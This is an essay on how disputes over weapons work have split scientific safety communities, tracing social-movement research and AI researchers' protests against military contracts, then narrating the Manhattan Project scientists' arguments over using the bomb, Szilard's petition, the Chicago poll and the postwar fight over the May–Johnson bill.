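# How disputes over weapons work have divided scientific and technology safety communities, from the Manhattan Project to AI

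## What a split over weapons work is, and how its effects can be judged

Scientists and engineers who organise to make a technology safer have often disagreed about whether to help armed forces use it. In 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, argued over whether to drop it on a city. Their successors argued over the hydrogen bomb, the Vietnam War, germ weapons and missile defence. Since 2018, people who work in artificial intelligence have had much the same argument about military contracts.

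Weapons work is research, engineering or advice that directly helps armed forces or intelligence agencies build or use weapons, targeting or surveillance systems. The choice it presents changes little from one technology to the next. Some people take part and hope to shape the outcome from within, while others refuse and press from outside through publicity or protest. Insiders tend to reason that the work will go ahead without them and that officials listen to people they know. Outsiders reply that officials can easily ignore private advice, and that an eminent name on the staff list makes a doubtful project look respectable. Both courses have drawbacks, since insiders usually cannot say in public what they know and outsiders soon lose access to that knowledge.

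A safety community is a group of people with technical knowledge of a technology who organise to reduce the harm it may do. Its members can argue about weapons work for years without breaking up. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019), a review of research on conflict inside social movements, therefore separates infighting from schism. Infighting is dissent among people who still belong together, and it need not end in a break. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* reserves "schism" for the formal severing of a relationship, as when some members leave because they cannot settle the quarrel. A split over weapons work is closer to schism than to infighting. It is an open division among people who had acted together, marked by resignations, rival organisations or contradictory public advice.

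### What people divide over

Some divisions concern the use of a weapon that already exists or soon will. Time is short by then, and the weapon's builders have little leverage left. Divisions over building a weapon come earlier, when the government still needs the scientists' labour and a refusal can hinder its plans. Divisions over advice concern people who may never work on a weapon themselves. During the Vietnam War, for example, physicists denounced colleagues for consulting for the Pentagon. A safety group may also divide over whether to discuss weapons at all. Members who agree on every other risk may prefer to leave the military out to keep the group together or the meeting short, as the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering did with biological warfare.

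Disputes over using a weapon, building one, and advising the military are worth separating because people who agree on one may disagree on another. Sorting people into pro-military and anti-military camps hides these differences. A physicist can oppose dropping a bomb, favour building a bigger one as a deterrent, and think scientists have a duty to advise the generals in either case.

A dispute between staff and management also differs from a split within a community. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats employees, the managers of AI organisations and the government as three separate actors with separate interests. When about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, they were opposing executives who could sign or drop the contract, rather than each other. The distinction is less clear when a company's founders come from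 the safety community, because the managers are then also former allies.

Employees who object to their employer's work can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16 per cent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. A refusal pledge is a public promise not to take part in a named kind of weapons work or accept money for it. Its purpose is to exert the same pressure as leaving would, without anyone having to resign.

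### How to tell whether a group has influence

A group's influence can be judged by its access to decision-makers, its hold on the agenda, the policies that governments or companies adopt and, less reliably, whether the organisation survives. These measures often lead to different conclusions about whether a group succeeded. In Belfield's judgement, campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, had put the subject firmly on the international agenda by 2020, but they had obtained neither a ban nor a halt to military research.

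*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, reports a study by the sociologists Doug McAdam and Yang Su on how Congress responded to protests against the Vietnam War. Violence and property damage by demonstrators were associated with more votes for peace, but also with Congress voting on the war less often. Police repression of demonstrators was associated with fewer votes for peace, but with Congress voting on the war more often.

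Access is also an unreliable measure. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, notes that the sociologist William Gamson, who studied American protest groups, counted a group as successful in one sense if it moved from outsider to accepted participant, even if it won no change in policy. When scientists advise on weapons, whether access counts as success is the point in dispute, since outsiders suspect that insiders get access instead of results. Survival is the weakest measure of all, since a movement can shrink because it got much of what it wanted, as the American campaign against nuclear testing did. Its national organisation, SANE, had 130 chapters and 25,000 members by 1958, but Kretschmer writes that the movement largely disbanded after the nuclear powers signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

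Influence can also be direct or indirect. A physicist might directly influence policy by persuading a president's adviser to drop a clause from a treaty draft, or indirectly by helping to make nuclear testing unpopular, in which case officials may respond to public opinion years later without knowing the physicist's name. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s wanted the superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. Although it never won a freeze, Fuller credits it with pushing President Reagan to soften his language about winning a nuclear war and with strengthening the supporters of arms control in Congress. Because insiders mostly have direct influence and outsiders mostly have indirect influence, a historian who looks only at meeting records will give insiders too much credit.

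### The case that experts need cohesion

Political scientists who study expert advice use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. The usual example in arms control is the group of American strategists and scientists whose ideas shaped the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) argues that such networks vary in strength, and that the more cohesive ones are more likely to get the policies they want. When recognised experts "speak with one voice", officials can take their advice as the considered consensus of those best placed to know. Cross gives the example of cholera, where governments could agree on international sanitary rules only after scientists had settled, in the late 1890s, whether a microbe or foul vapours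 caused the disease.

Cross offers this as a hypothesis. The firmer part of the article summarizes, under five headings, what earlier studies found about when experts persuade. Belfield applied these headings to AI researchers as they stood in 2020.

| Heading | Cross: experts persuade more easily when | Belfield on AI researchers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope conditions | the issue is new or complex and politically prominent, or officials are unhappy with past policy | Favourable: AI was all of the first three |
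| Political opportunity | they can reach every top decision-maker and anticipate what other actors want | Favourable: good access to executives and officials |
| Phase of the process | they shape the opening terms of debate, or work on its technical stages | Favourable, though the terms were beginning to set |
| Coalition building | rival networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims, and the experts share high professional norms and status | Fairly cohesive, with the future unclear |
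| Coherence of the policy field | respected numbers exist, the issue concerns natural more than social systems, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions | Favourable: respected data on bias and error, though none on the human cost of autonomous weapons |

Only the coalition heading concerns unity, and unity there is judged relative to the opponent's, so a divided community can still prevail over a more divided one. Belfield warned that the network in favour of working with armed forces might turn out to be more cohesive than the critics of military AI. Two other conditions, access and a good fit with existing institutions, plainly favour insiders, because people who refuse to advise a defence ministry give up access, and a demand to abolish a class of weapon does not fit existing institutions.

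Cross measures cohesion by how a profession selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. People with these ties can disagree on substance and still reach a common position. On this account, a quarrel over one weapon does limited damage unless the two sides stop meeting.

Critics doubt that epistemic communities influence decisions about war. Ronald Krebs, whom Cross quotes at length, grants that experts may settle technical questions, including the details of how to use military force, but thinks that leaders seldom form their basic views of world politics that way. Cross answers that many epistemic communities sit inside government and so have access to decision-makers. That may be right, but it doesn't address experts outside government.

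Belfield adds two accounts in which knowledge matters less than labour. One is bargaining. Workers do well when they can impose costs on management and bear their own, and AI researchers in 2020 were scarce, hard to replace and very well paid. Specialists with little experience could earn \$300,000 to \$500,000 a year. Companies that sold to the public also had a reputation to protect, so Google was easier to embarrass than Palantir, a data company that depends on large clients. The lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements weakened the researchers' position. Estimates of the world's AI talent ran from about 22,400 people to 300,000, so nobody knew how scarce the researchers really were.

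The other account borrows the idea of a veto player from the study of legislatures, where it means anyone whose consent a change requires. Belfield suggests that American officials and company managers thought they were arranging military AI between themselves, then discovered that employees also held a veto. That veto lasts only until the government can find others to do the work. It can only block changes, so employees can use it to keep their company out of a weapons programme but not to obtain a treaty.

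### The case that a militant wing helps

The opposite prediction is that a movement gains from having members who alarm officials. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines studied it in the American civil rights movement. In Fuller's summary of his work, officials faced with militants prefer to bargain with moderates, outside donors give the moderates more money, and the moderates grow bolder. In the 1950s, white authorities in the Deep South treated the NAACP, the oldest of the large civil rights organisations, as intolerably radical. It looked moderate by comparison after groups that used sit-ins appeared in the early 1960s, and contributions to it rose tenfold over several years.

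Donations might have risen anyway, which is why researchers run experiments. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, had 1,656 Americans read about two climate groups. The first group's aim and tactics varied at random. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year, and its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same account of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderates was 69 out of 100 among people who had read about peaceful marchers and 73 among those who had read about stone-throwers. Willingness to sign a petition or attend an event for the moderates was also higher, at 53 against 49. The first group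 itself had less support when it was described as violent. An earlier experiment on animal rights, with 1,116 people, gave a similar result, 5.01 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In both experiments, the gain in support for the moderates was real but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

This finding applies less well to scientists than it first appears. Violent or destructive tactics produced the effect, while making the group's aims more extreme did not increase support for the moderates. Scientists who refuse weapons work mostly have radical aims but use mild methods, such as signing letters and declining grants. The participants were also members of the public, and the officials who decide on weapons may judge differently. Simpson and colleagues add that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to see, and that opponents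 in real disputes work hard to make moderates and radicals look like one group.

Later experiments leave the size and form of the effect uncertain. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one with 485 people on a British university's catering policy and one with 455 people on American opposition to fracking. Moderates gained support in the first, and radicals lost support in the second. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, is more relevant to splits because some of its moderates openly distanced themselves from the radicals, which improved the moderates' standing with the public. This suggests that a public break can help at least the side that looks reasonable afterwards.

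The best-known historical evidence suggests the opposite. Gamson (1990), in a book first published in 1975, randomly selected 53 protest groups from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945 and recorded each one's outcome. By Fuller's account, 49 per cent succeeded, meaning they won most or all of the advantages they sought. Groups that suffered a schism succeeded less often, and a 1992 reanalysis of the data confirmed this. The reason is probably that factions compete for the same money and members and put their effort into fighting each other. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found in data on 53 American groups that those with many strong alliances did better than those that fought alone. Gamson also wrote that internal division "is a misery that few challenging groups escape completely."

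But Ghaziani and Kretschmer object that Gamson measured conflict only by formal schism, so a group that argued fiercely and stayed together counted as undivided. He also studied single organisations, whereas a radical flank is usually a separate organisation in the same movement, so both findings can be true. A split may weaken a society of scientists and still help its cause, if the new society recruits people the old one would have lost. That happened when conservative members from Ohio left the National Organization for Women over abortion and later founded their own league, which took in women uneasy with the issue. In the nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, Kretschmer reports that polite lobbyists and radicals who poured their own blood on weapons fought for control of one movement until progress stalled.

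### Why the evidence is thin

There are few cases of scientists splitting over weapons, perhaps a dozen that anyone has studied closely, and they are not a random sample. Historians write about the bomb and Vietnam because those were momentous. Cross complains that research on expert communities consists mostly of single case studies. Gamson did choose his groups at random, but they belong to the period before scientists organised around nuclear weapons. Splits that went badly are also overrepresented, because a quarrel that a group settles in committee leaves little trace. Kretschmer adds that when a movement declines, people look for someone to blame and notice then the disagreements that had been there from the start.

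Cause and effect are even harder to establish. A group's influence may collapse in the same year that its members fall out, but that year may also have brought the end of a war, a change of administration or a rival state's weapons test. A third event may cause both the decline and the division. Even a victory can do this, because members who cared only about that issue then leave. Defeat can also cause a split, since people who have already lost the argument inside have the most reason to resign and protest publicly. Blaming a split for a defeat, or crediting it with a success, requires knowing what officials had decided before anyone left.

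## The Manhattan Project scientists disagree about using the bomb, 1944–1945

Fear of Germany brought most of the atomic scientists into the bomb project. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and many of the physicists working for the Allies were refugees who were sure Hitler would use a bomb if he had one. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat later explained in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, an article for *Physics Today*, that they believed only the threat of immediate retaliation could stop Hitler. People with very different politics could accept this reasoning because they did not have to decide what the bomb would be for if Germany lost.

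The officials in charge had Japan in mind as the target. Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that the committee overseeing the project was already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target in May 1943, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the project, wrote in an April 1945 memorandum that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (reproduced in Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). A month earlier, he had noted that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Germany's collapse therefore removed the scientists' main reason for the work but did not change the government's plans.

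How much this troubled people depended on where they worked. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, everyone was racing to finish. Many years later, Richard Feynman said with regret that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. Staff at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago had by then solved most of the problems in designing the reactors that made plutonium, so they had time to talk about the postwar world. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. According to Byers, they got around the order by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where the people supposedly waiting their turn held the real discussion.

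### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team led by James Chadwick. At dinner in Chadwick's house that March, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, but he stayed for another nine months. Late that year an American intelligence mission found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project. Chadwick told Rotblat, who then left. He explained his departure publicly only in 1985, in an essay excerpted as *Rotblat Account*. Rotblat told the physicist and writer Jeremy Bernstein that he quit because of the news about Germany rather than Groves's remark. Bernstein, who described their emails in The New York Review of Books in 2005, knew of no other scientist who quit for the same reason.

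Security officers made it difficult for Rotblat to leave the Manhattan Project. They had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the conversations reported in it were invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. In Bernstein's account, the officers threatened him with arrest. The agreed explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, after a box holding all his research notes and letters had vanished on the train to New York. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met.

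Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that Rotblat left partly out of conscience and partly because the British pushed him out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their former chief, a known Communist, in Paris. Chadwick could calm the dispute by removing foreigners from the British team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. The two accounts are compatible, and when Rotblat first published his story, he warned that it left out personal matters of some importance.

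Nobody at Los Alamos had heard of Rotblat's example, so nobody could follow it. In Hirschman's terms, he had exit without voice. He knew from conversations before and after he left why others had stayed. Some wanted to see whether the calculations were right and planned to argue about using the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most, in Rotblat's opinion, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how it was used.

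### The Franck Report and the panel's reply

Some scientists had already tried to persuade political leaders directly. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before an arms race began. Churchill was so angry that he wanted Bohr locked up, as von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer*. Leo Szilard tried next. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and prompted Albert Einstein's letter to Roosevelt that helped start the American project. Einstein wrote a second letter asking Roosevelt to see Szilard, but it lay unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died in April 1945. Szilard then saw James Byrnes, soon to be President Truman's secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

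Advice on the bomb now went through the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators chaired by Secretary of War Henry Stimson. Its Scientific Panel had four physicists: Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos; Arthur Compton, director of the Met Lab; Ernest Lawrence; and Enrico Fermi. The panel attended the committee's meeting on 31 May. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

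Compton briefed senior Met Lab staff the next day. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states in *The Franck Report* (2017) that he reported the committee's conclusions, but Byers finds that he seems to have told them about the committee without mentioning that it would advise immediate use. If Byers is right, the Chicago scientists spent the next week arguing against a recommendation they did not know the committee had made.

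A committee of seven under James Franck, a German refugee who had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War, finished what became known as *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted most of it. The committee began from the premise that the United States could not keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. They wrote that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and that a country of that size would surely find uranium. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good forecast, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

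The Franck Report argued that a bigger arsenal would not make the United States safe, because nuclear weapons favour whoever strikes first. The country would be unusually exposed because its industry and people were concentrated in a few cities. Protecting it without a treaty would mean spreading factories and population so widely that no 500 square miles were worth attacking, which the report considered barely practicable. It saw an international agreement as the better hope. Since every country had reason to want one, the report argued, mistrust was the only obstacle, so how the Americans first revealed the bomb would matter a great deal.

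The Franck Report argued that if international control of nuclear weapons was achievable, a surprise attack on Japan would wreck it, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly built the bomb, used it without warning and then proposed to abolish it. The report recommended first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterward, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If control was not achievable, the report considered the attack an even worse idea, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", because it would start the arms race at once. In that case, it argued, the United States should keep quiet and build up its lead, since a substantial stock of bombs was still five or six years away.

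The Franck Report made a shrewd case to the War Department, appealing to American security more than to pity for the Japanese. But an official who accepted its whole argument would still have had to choose between showing the bomb to the world and hiding it. The report also gave no design for a demonstration that might make Japan surrender, and nobody else on the project had produced one. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, points out that Manhattan Project scientists spent great effort on making the bombs deadlier and none on working out how to use them to end the war without bloodshed.

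Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Compton had added a covering note, in which he complained that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save, or the danger that the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring if the bomb went unused. Byers considers both complaints mistaken. She is plainly right about the first, because Franck and his colleagues had written that the loss of trust might outweigh "the saving of American lives".

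The Scientific Panel replied on 16 June in a two-page paper signed by Oppenheimer, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel's four members first advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China that a bomb might be ready during the war, and asking for their suggestions on cooperation. They reported that their colleagues were "not unanimous". Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and thought using it would weaken the American position in later talks. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives, and believed it would also improve the chances of preventing future wars. The panel's view was closer to the second group's, and they wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended by saying that scientists had no special competence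 in political or military questions.

Byers relates Compton's later account that Lawrence agreed only reluctantly. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, part of a history of the Manhattan Project, records that the committee thought Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he met the Allied leaders in Germany in July. The panel had advised going further and asking the allies for suggestions.

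### Szilard's petition

Szilard had signed the Franck Report, which argued from national interest, but he now asked scientists to object on moral grounds. His first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, ended with a flat request that the United States not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It also compared the American bombing of Japanese cities with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this draft.

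Szilard sent copies of his petition to the project's other sites with a covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He admitted that the petition had little chance of changing anything, but he wanted a large number of scientists to be on record. Many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, he wrote, although those Germans would have risked their lives, while the atomic scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. On the same day, Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to ask for information about Szilard. In that letter, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he accused Szilard of less than wholehearted cooperation over security.

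Szilard softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, dropped the comparison with the German raids. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Someone who expected Japan to refuse could sign it and still expect the bombing to go ahead.

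Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the petition. Apart from him and the physicist Eugene Wigner, few were eminent, and many were research assistants or junior chemists. The Franck Report had made a strategic case against a surprise attack, while the petition made a moral one. Even in Chicago, only two of the report's seven signatories, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, also signed the petition.

Wigner carried the petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Howard Gest, a young chemist who signed it there, later reviewed the archive file in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He found at least 67 signatures on a separate Oak Ridge text, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. He counted about 152 signatures on three versions. More people might have signed, but the military authorities stopped the petition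 from circulating, saying it revealed that a bomb was nearly ready.

Szilard's petition hardly circulated at Los Alamos. He had asked Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian, to collect signatures there, but Teller declined in early July, in a letter now published as *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). Teller saw no hope of outlawing any single weapon. He thought the only hope was to convince the public that another war would be fatal, for which "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He added that scientists were not entitled to a voice in how the bomb was used just because they had happened to build it.

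Teller later gave a different account, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes in *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He said Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention" by saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. But the letter shows little sign that Oppenheimer had overruled him. Wellerstein notes that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy with a message saying he believed they agreed on the main points. Oppenheimer may well have discouraged him, but Teller also had his own reasons, which were probably common at Los Alamos.

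### The Chicago poll

While Szilard was revising the petition, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the Met Lab, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. Each person answered by putting a number in an envelope. About two-thirds of the scientific staff in those sections took part. His memorandum, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), lists five options, shortened slightly here.

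| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new opportunity to surrender before "full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
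| 4. Withhold military use, but show the weapons' effectiveness in a public experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

The poll's overall result depends on how the second option, chosen by 46 per cent, is counted. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's day-to-day administration under Groves, added it to the first option's 15 per cent and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added it to the third option's 26 per cent and found that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration and a chance to surrender before full use.

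Nobody defined "a military demonstration in Japan", so the wording allows either reading. It could mean bombing an isolated naval base after a warning, or bombing a city and threatening more. Under the second meaning, an official could describe Hiroshima as the demonstration. The voters had no chance to discuss the options and may not all have understood them in the same way.

In July 1945 Nichols told Groves that the scientists' papers, taken together, generally supported "the present plans for use of the weapon". The poll of Chicago scientists does not support his claim. The plan was to attack without warning as soon as the bombs were ready, and only 15 per cent chose the first option, which would have allowed that. Szilard's supporters could not claim the majority either. Some 87 per cent chose an option that eventually allowed full military use, and none of the five options mentioned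 publishing the surrender terms, which was the condition in the final petition. Most of the Chicago scientists seem to have wanted a step between keeping the bomb secret and destroying a city, but they did not agree on what it should be.

### Would unity have mattered?

At his colleagues' urging, Szilard gave the petition to Compton to send through official channels, in an envelope marked for the president. It passed slowly from Compton to Nichols to Groves, and reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. Nichols had recommended sending it on to the president, on the grounds that this would make it easier to keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels. Stimson's staff filed it as secret instead, and five days later the Air Force bombed Hiroshima.

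In a 1946 memorandum that Gest reproduces, R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded why officials ignored seventy scientists. The first reason was that the proper authorities had already settled the question of use. The second was that the scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The second reason is the best evidence that the division did harm, because it shows that officials could ignore the seventy when four more senior scientists had already spoken for them. However, the first reason would have been enough for officials to ignore them even without the second.

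The dates support him. The Interim Committee made its recommendation ten days before Franck and colleagues finished writing, and Stimson's diary for 6 June suggests that Truman had decided by then. Burr describes two positions among historians on how much of a decision Truman made. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin believe that he made a real choice among forms of diplomacy and warfare, in which case a joint protest by the project's leaders might have had some effect. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans.

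The experience of Ralph Bard, under-secretary of the Navy, supports Bernstein and Norris. Bard sat on the Interim Committee, dissented from its advice to attack without warning, and made the case against an invasion to Truman in person at the White House. No scientist on either side of the argument had better access, yet the plans did not change. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and concluded that it would not be enough after so terrible a war, though this recollection dates from well after the event.

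A united protest would also have needed some means of pressure. Secrecy ruled out an appeal to the public or Congress. Because the project told people only what their own jobs required, many workers didn't know they were making a bomb and could not have signed a petition about it. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. Refusing to work might have been more effective, but the opposition was strongest in Chicago, where the essential work was mostly over, and weakest at Los Alamos, where the Army still needed everyone. A strike at Los Alamos in the spring of 1945 could have delayed the bomb, but nothing suggests that more than a handful of people there would have joined.

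Only through the four advisers, therefore, could the outcome plausibly have been different. Byers says they "mediated", and there is a fair case for that word. Compton let Franck organise the committee, forwarded its report, commissioned the poll and passed on the petition. The panel told Stimson that scientists disagreed and accurately stated the reasons for a demonstration. It also proposed consulting the Soviet Union, which went beyond a narrow question about Japan and took up part of what Bohr and Franck wanted. Von Hippel criticises the Interim Committee for asking only whether a demonstration could end the war as effectively as bombing cities, which left out the lesson the Soviets would draw from a surprise attack. The panel did at least raise relations with the Soviets, though its answer on use was the one the committee expected.

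But Compton attached a rebuttal to the Franck Report before delivering it, which a mediator would not usually do. Officials had appointed the panel's members, whose colleagues had not chosen them as representatives, and Oppenheimer was already helping to plan the attack. In May he had advised the Army on the radiation hazards of a detonation, and he was closely involved with the committee picking target cities. The panel's four members also disclaimed any special political competence in the same paper in which they recommended military use. If Teller remembered correctly, Oppenheimer used that lack of competence as a reason for other scientists to stay silent. The panel reported their colleagues' views honestly enough and then advised against them. Because officials already intended to use the bomb, this advice probably did more to confirm the decision than to cause it.

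By the end of the summer, the two sides had very different standing in Washington. On 17 August the panel sent Stimson the *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which gave the advice on future atomic work that the Interim Committee had requested. The petitioners had not been asked for advice. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition from the archive, found two lists in which the Army sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many had left the project. He infers that the Army used the lists for retaliation. The museum reports that few signers continued to work on weapons, though some did not want to.

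When Szilard tried to release the petition after Hiroshima, Groves's office had it reclassified as secret. An officer said he could only guess at Groves's reason, but supposed the general was worried that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958. When scientists from the project's sites began to organise and lobby Congress in the autumn of 1945, most Americans had no reason to think that the people who built the bomb had disagreed about dropping it.

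## The atomic scientists' movement after the war, 1945–1954

Within weeks of Hiroshima, scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratories began to form associations. The Chicago group formed in September 1945, and its members included Szilard, Franck and Daniels, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007). At first these groups kept quiet in public because the War Department had asked them, as Szilard put it, "to exercise the greatest possible reserve". In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a thesis on the movement, Drueding (2004) attributes the request to Groves and thinks laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton probably passed it on. The groups stayed quiet until 3 October, when the War Department released its plan for governing atomic energy in peacetime.

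### The May–Johnson bill

The War Department had drafted the bill, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it. It proposed a part-time commission with wide powers over nuclear research, and serving officers could sit on it. Anyone who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a fine of \$100,000. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought the bill's purpose was to keep the military in charge of research. They had tolerated military control during the war, but now they wanted to exchange results freely again. Von Hippel adds that the younger scientists expected the bill to bring even university research under military secrecy.

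Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who had all sat on the wartime Scientific Panel, signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. They had some misgivings, but the laboratories couldn't plan for peacetime without a law. They also knew the War Department's officials personally, and probably had less reason to fear them than a junior chemist whom the Army had forbidden to meet with groups of colleagues.

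Much as in June 1945, senior advisers were on one side and the laboratory staff on the other. But everybody now knew about the bomb, so the staff could take their case to newspapers and Congress. According to Drueding, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington by 31 October to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. Time magazine's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, and that the House Military Affairs Committee, flooded with protests from scientists, had begun to overhaul the bill.

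Senator Arthur Vandenberg then used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute that put civilians in charge. Groves opposed it for its weak security provisions, its small military presence and its requirement that commissioners serve full-time.

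The scientists can fairly claim most of the credit for stopping May–Johnson, which had the backing of the War Department and the country's best-known physicists and was moving quickly until the laboratory staff objected. They can claim less credit for the law that replaced it, because Vandenberg and McMahon had the votes and the committee, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes civic, farm, women's and labour groups joining the push for civilian control. The open disagreement with Oppenheimer and the others does not seem to have hurt the younger scientists. It may have helped them, since nobody could now tell Congress that the Scientific Panel spoke for everyone, as officials had said in response to Szilard's petition.

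### What the 1946 Act gave and withheld

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It transferred the Army's atomic programme to a full-time Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all fissionable material and almost every plant that could make it in quantity. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians would advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters. The Act also directed the Commission to support research by universities and private bodies, including work on nuclear medicine and industrial uses.

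The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. The Act subordinated all its peaceful aims to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". A serving officer had to run the Commission's weapons division. A Military Liaison Committee could object to anything the Commission did or failed to do, and its objections could go through the secretaries of War and the Navy to the president. Civilian custody of finished weapons proved temporary. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the armed forces had custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward, though they still needed the president's authority to use them.

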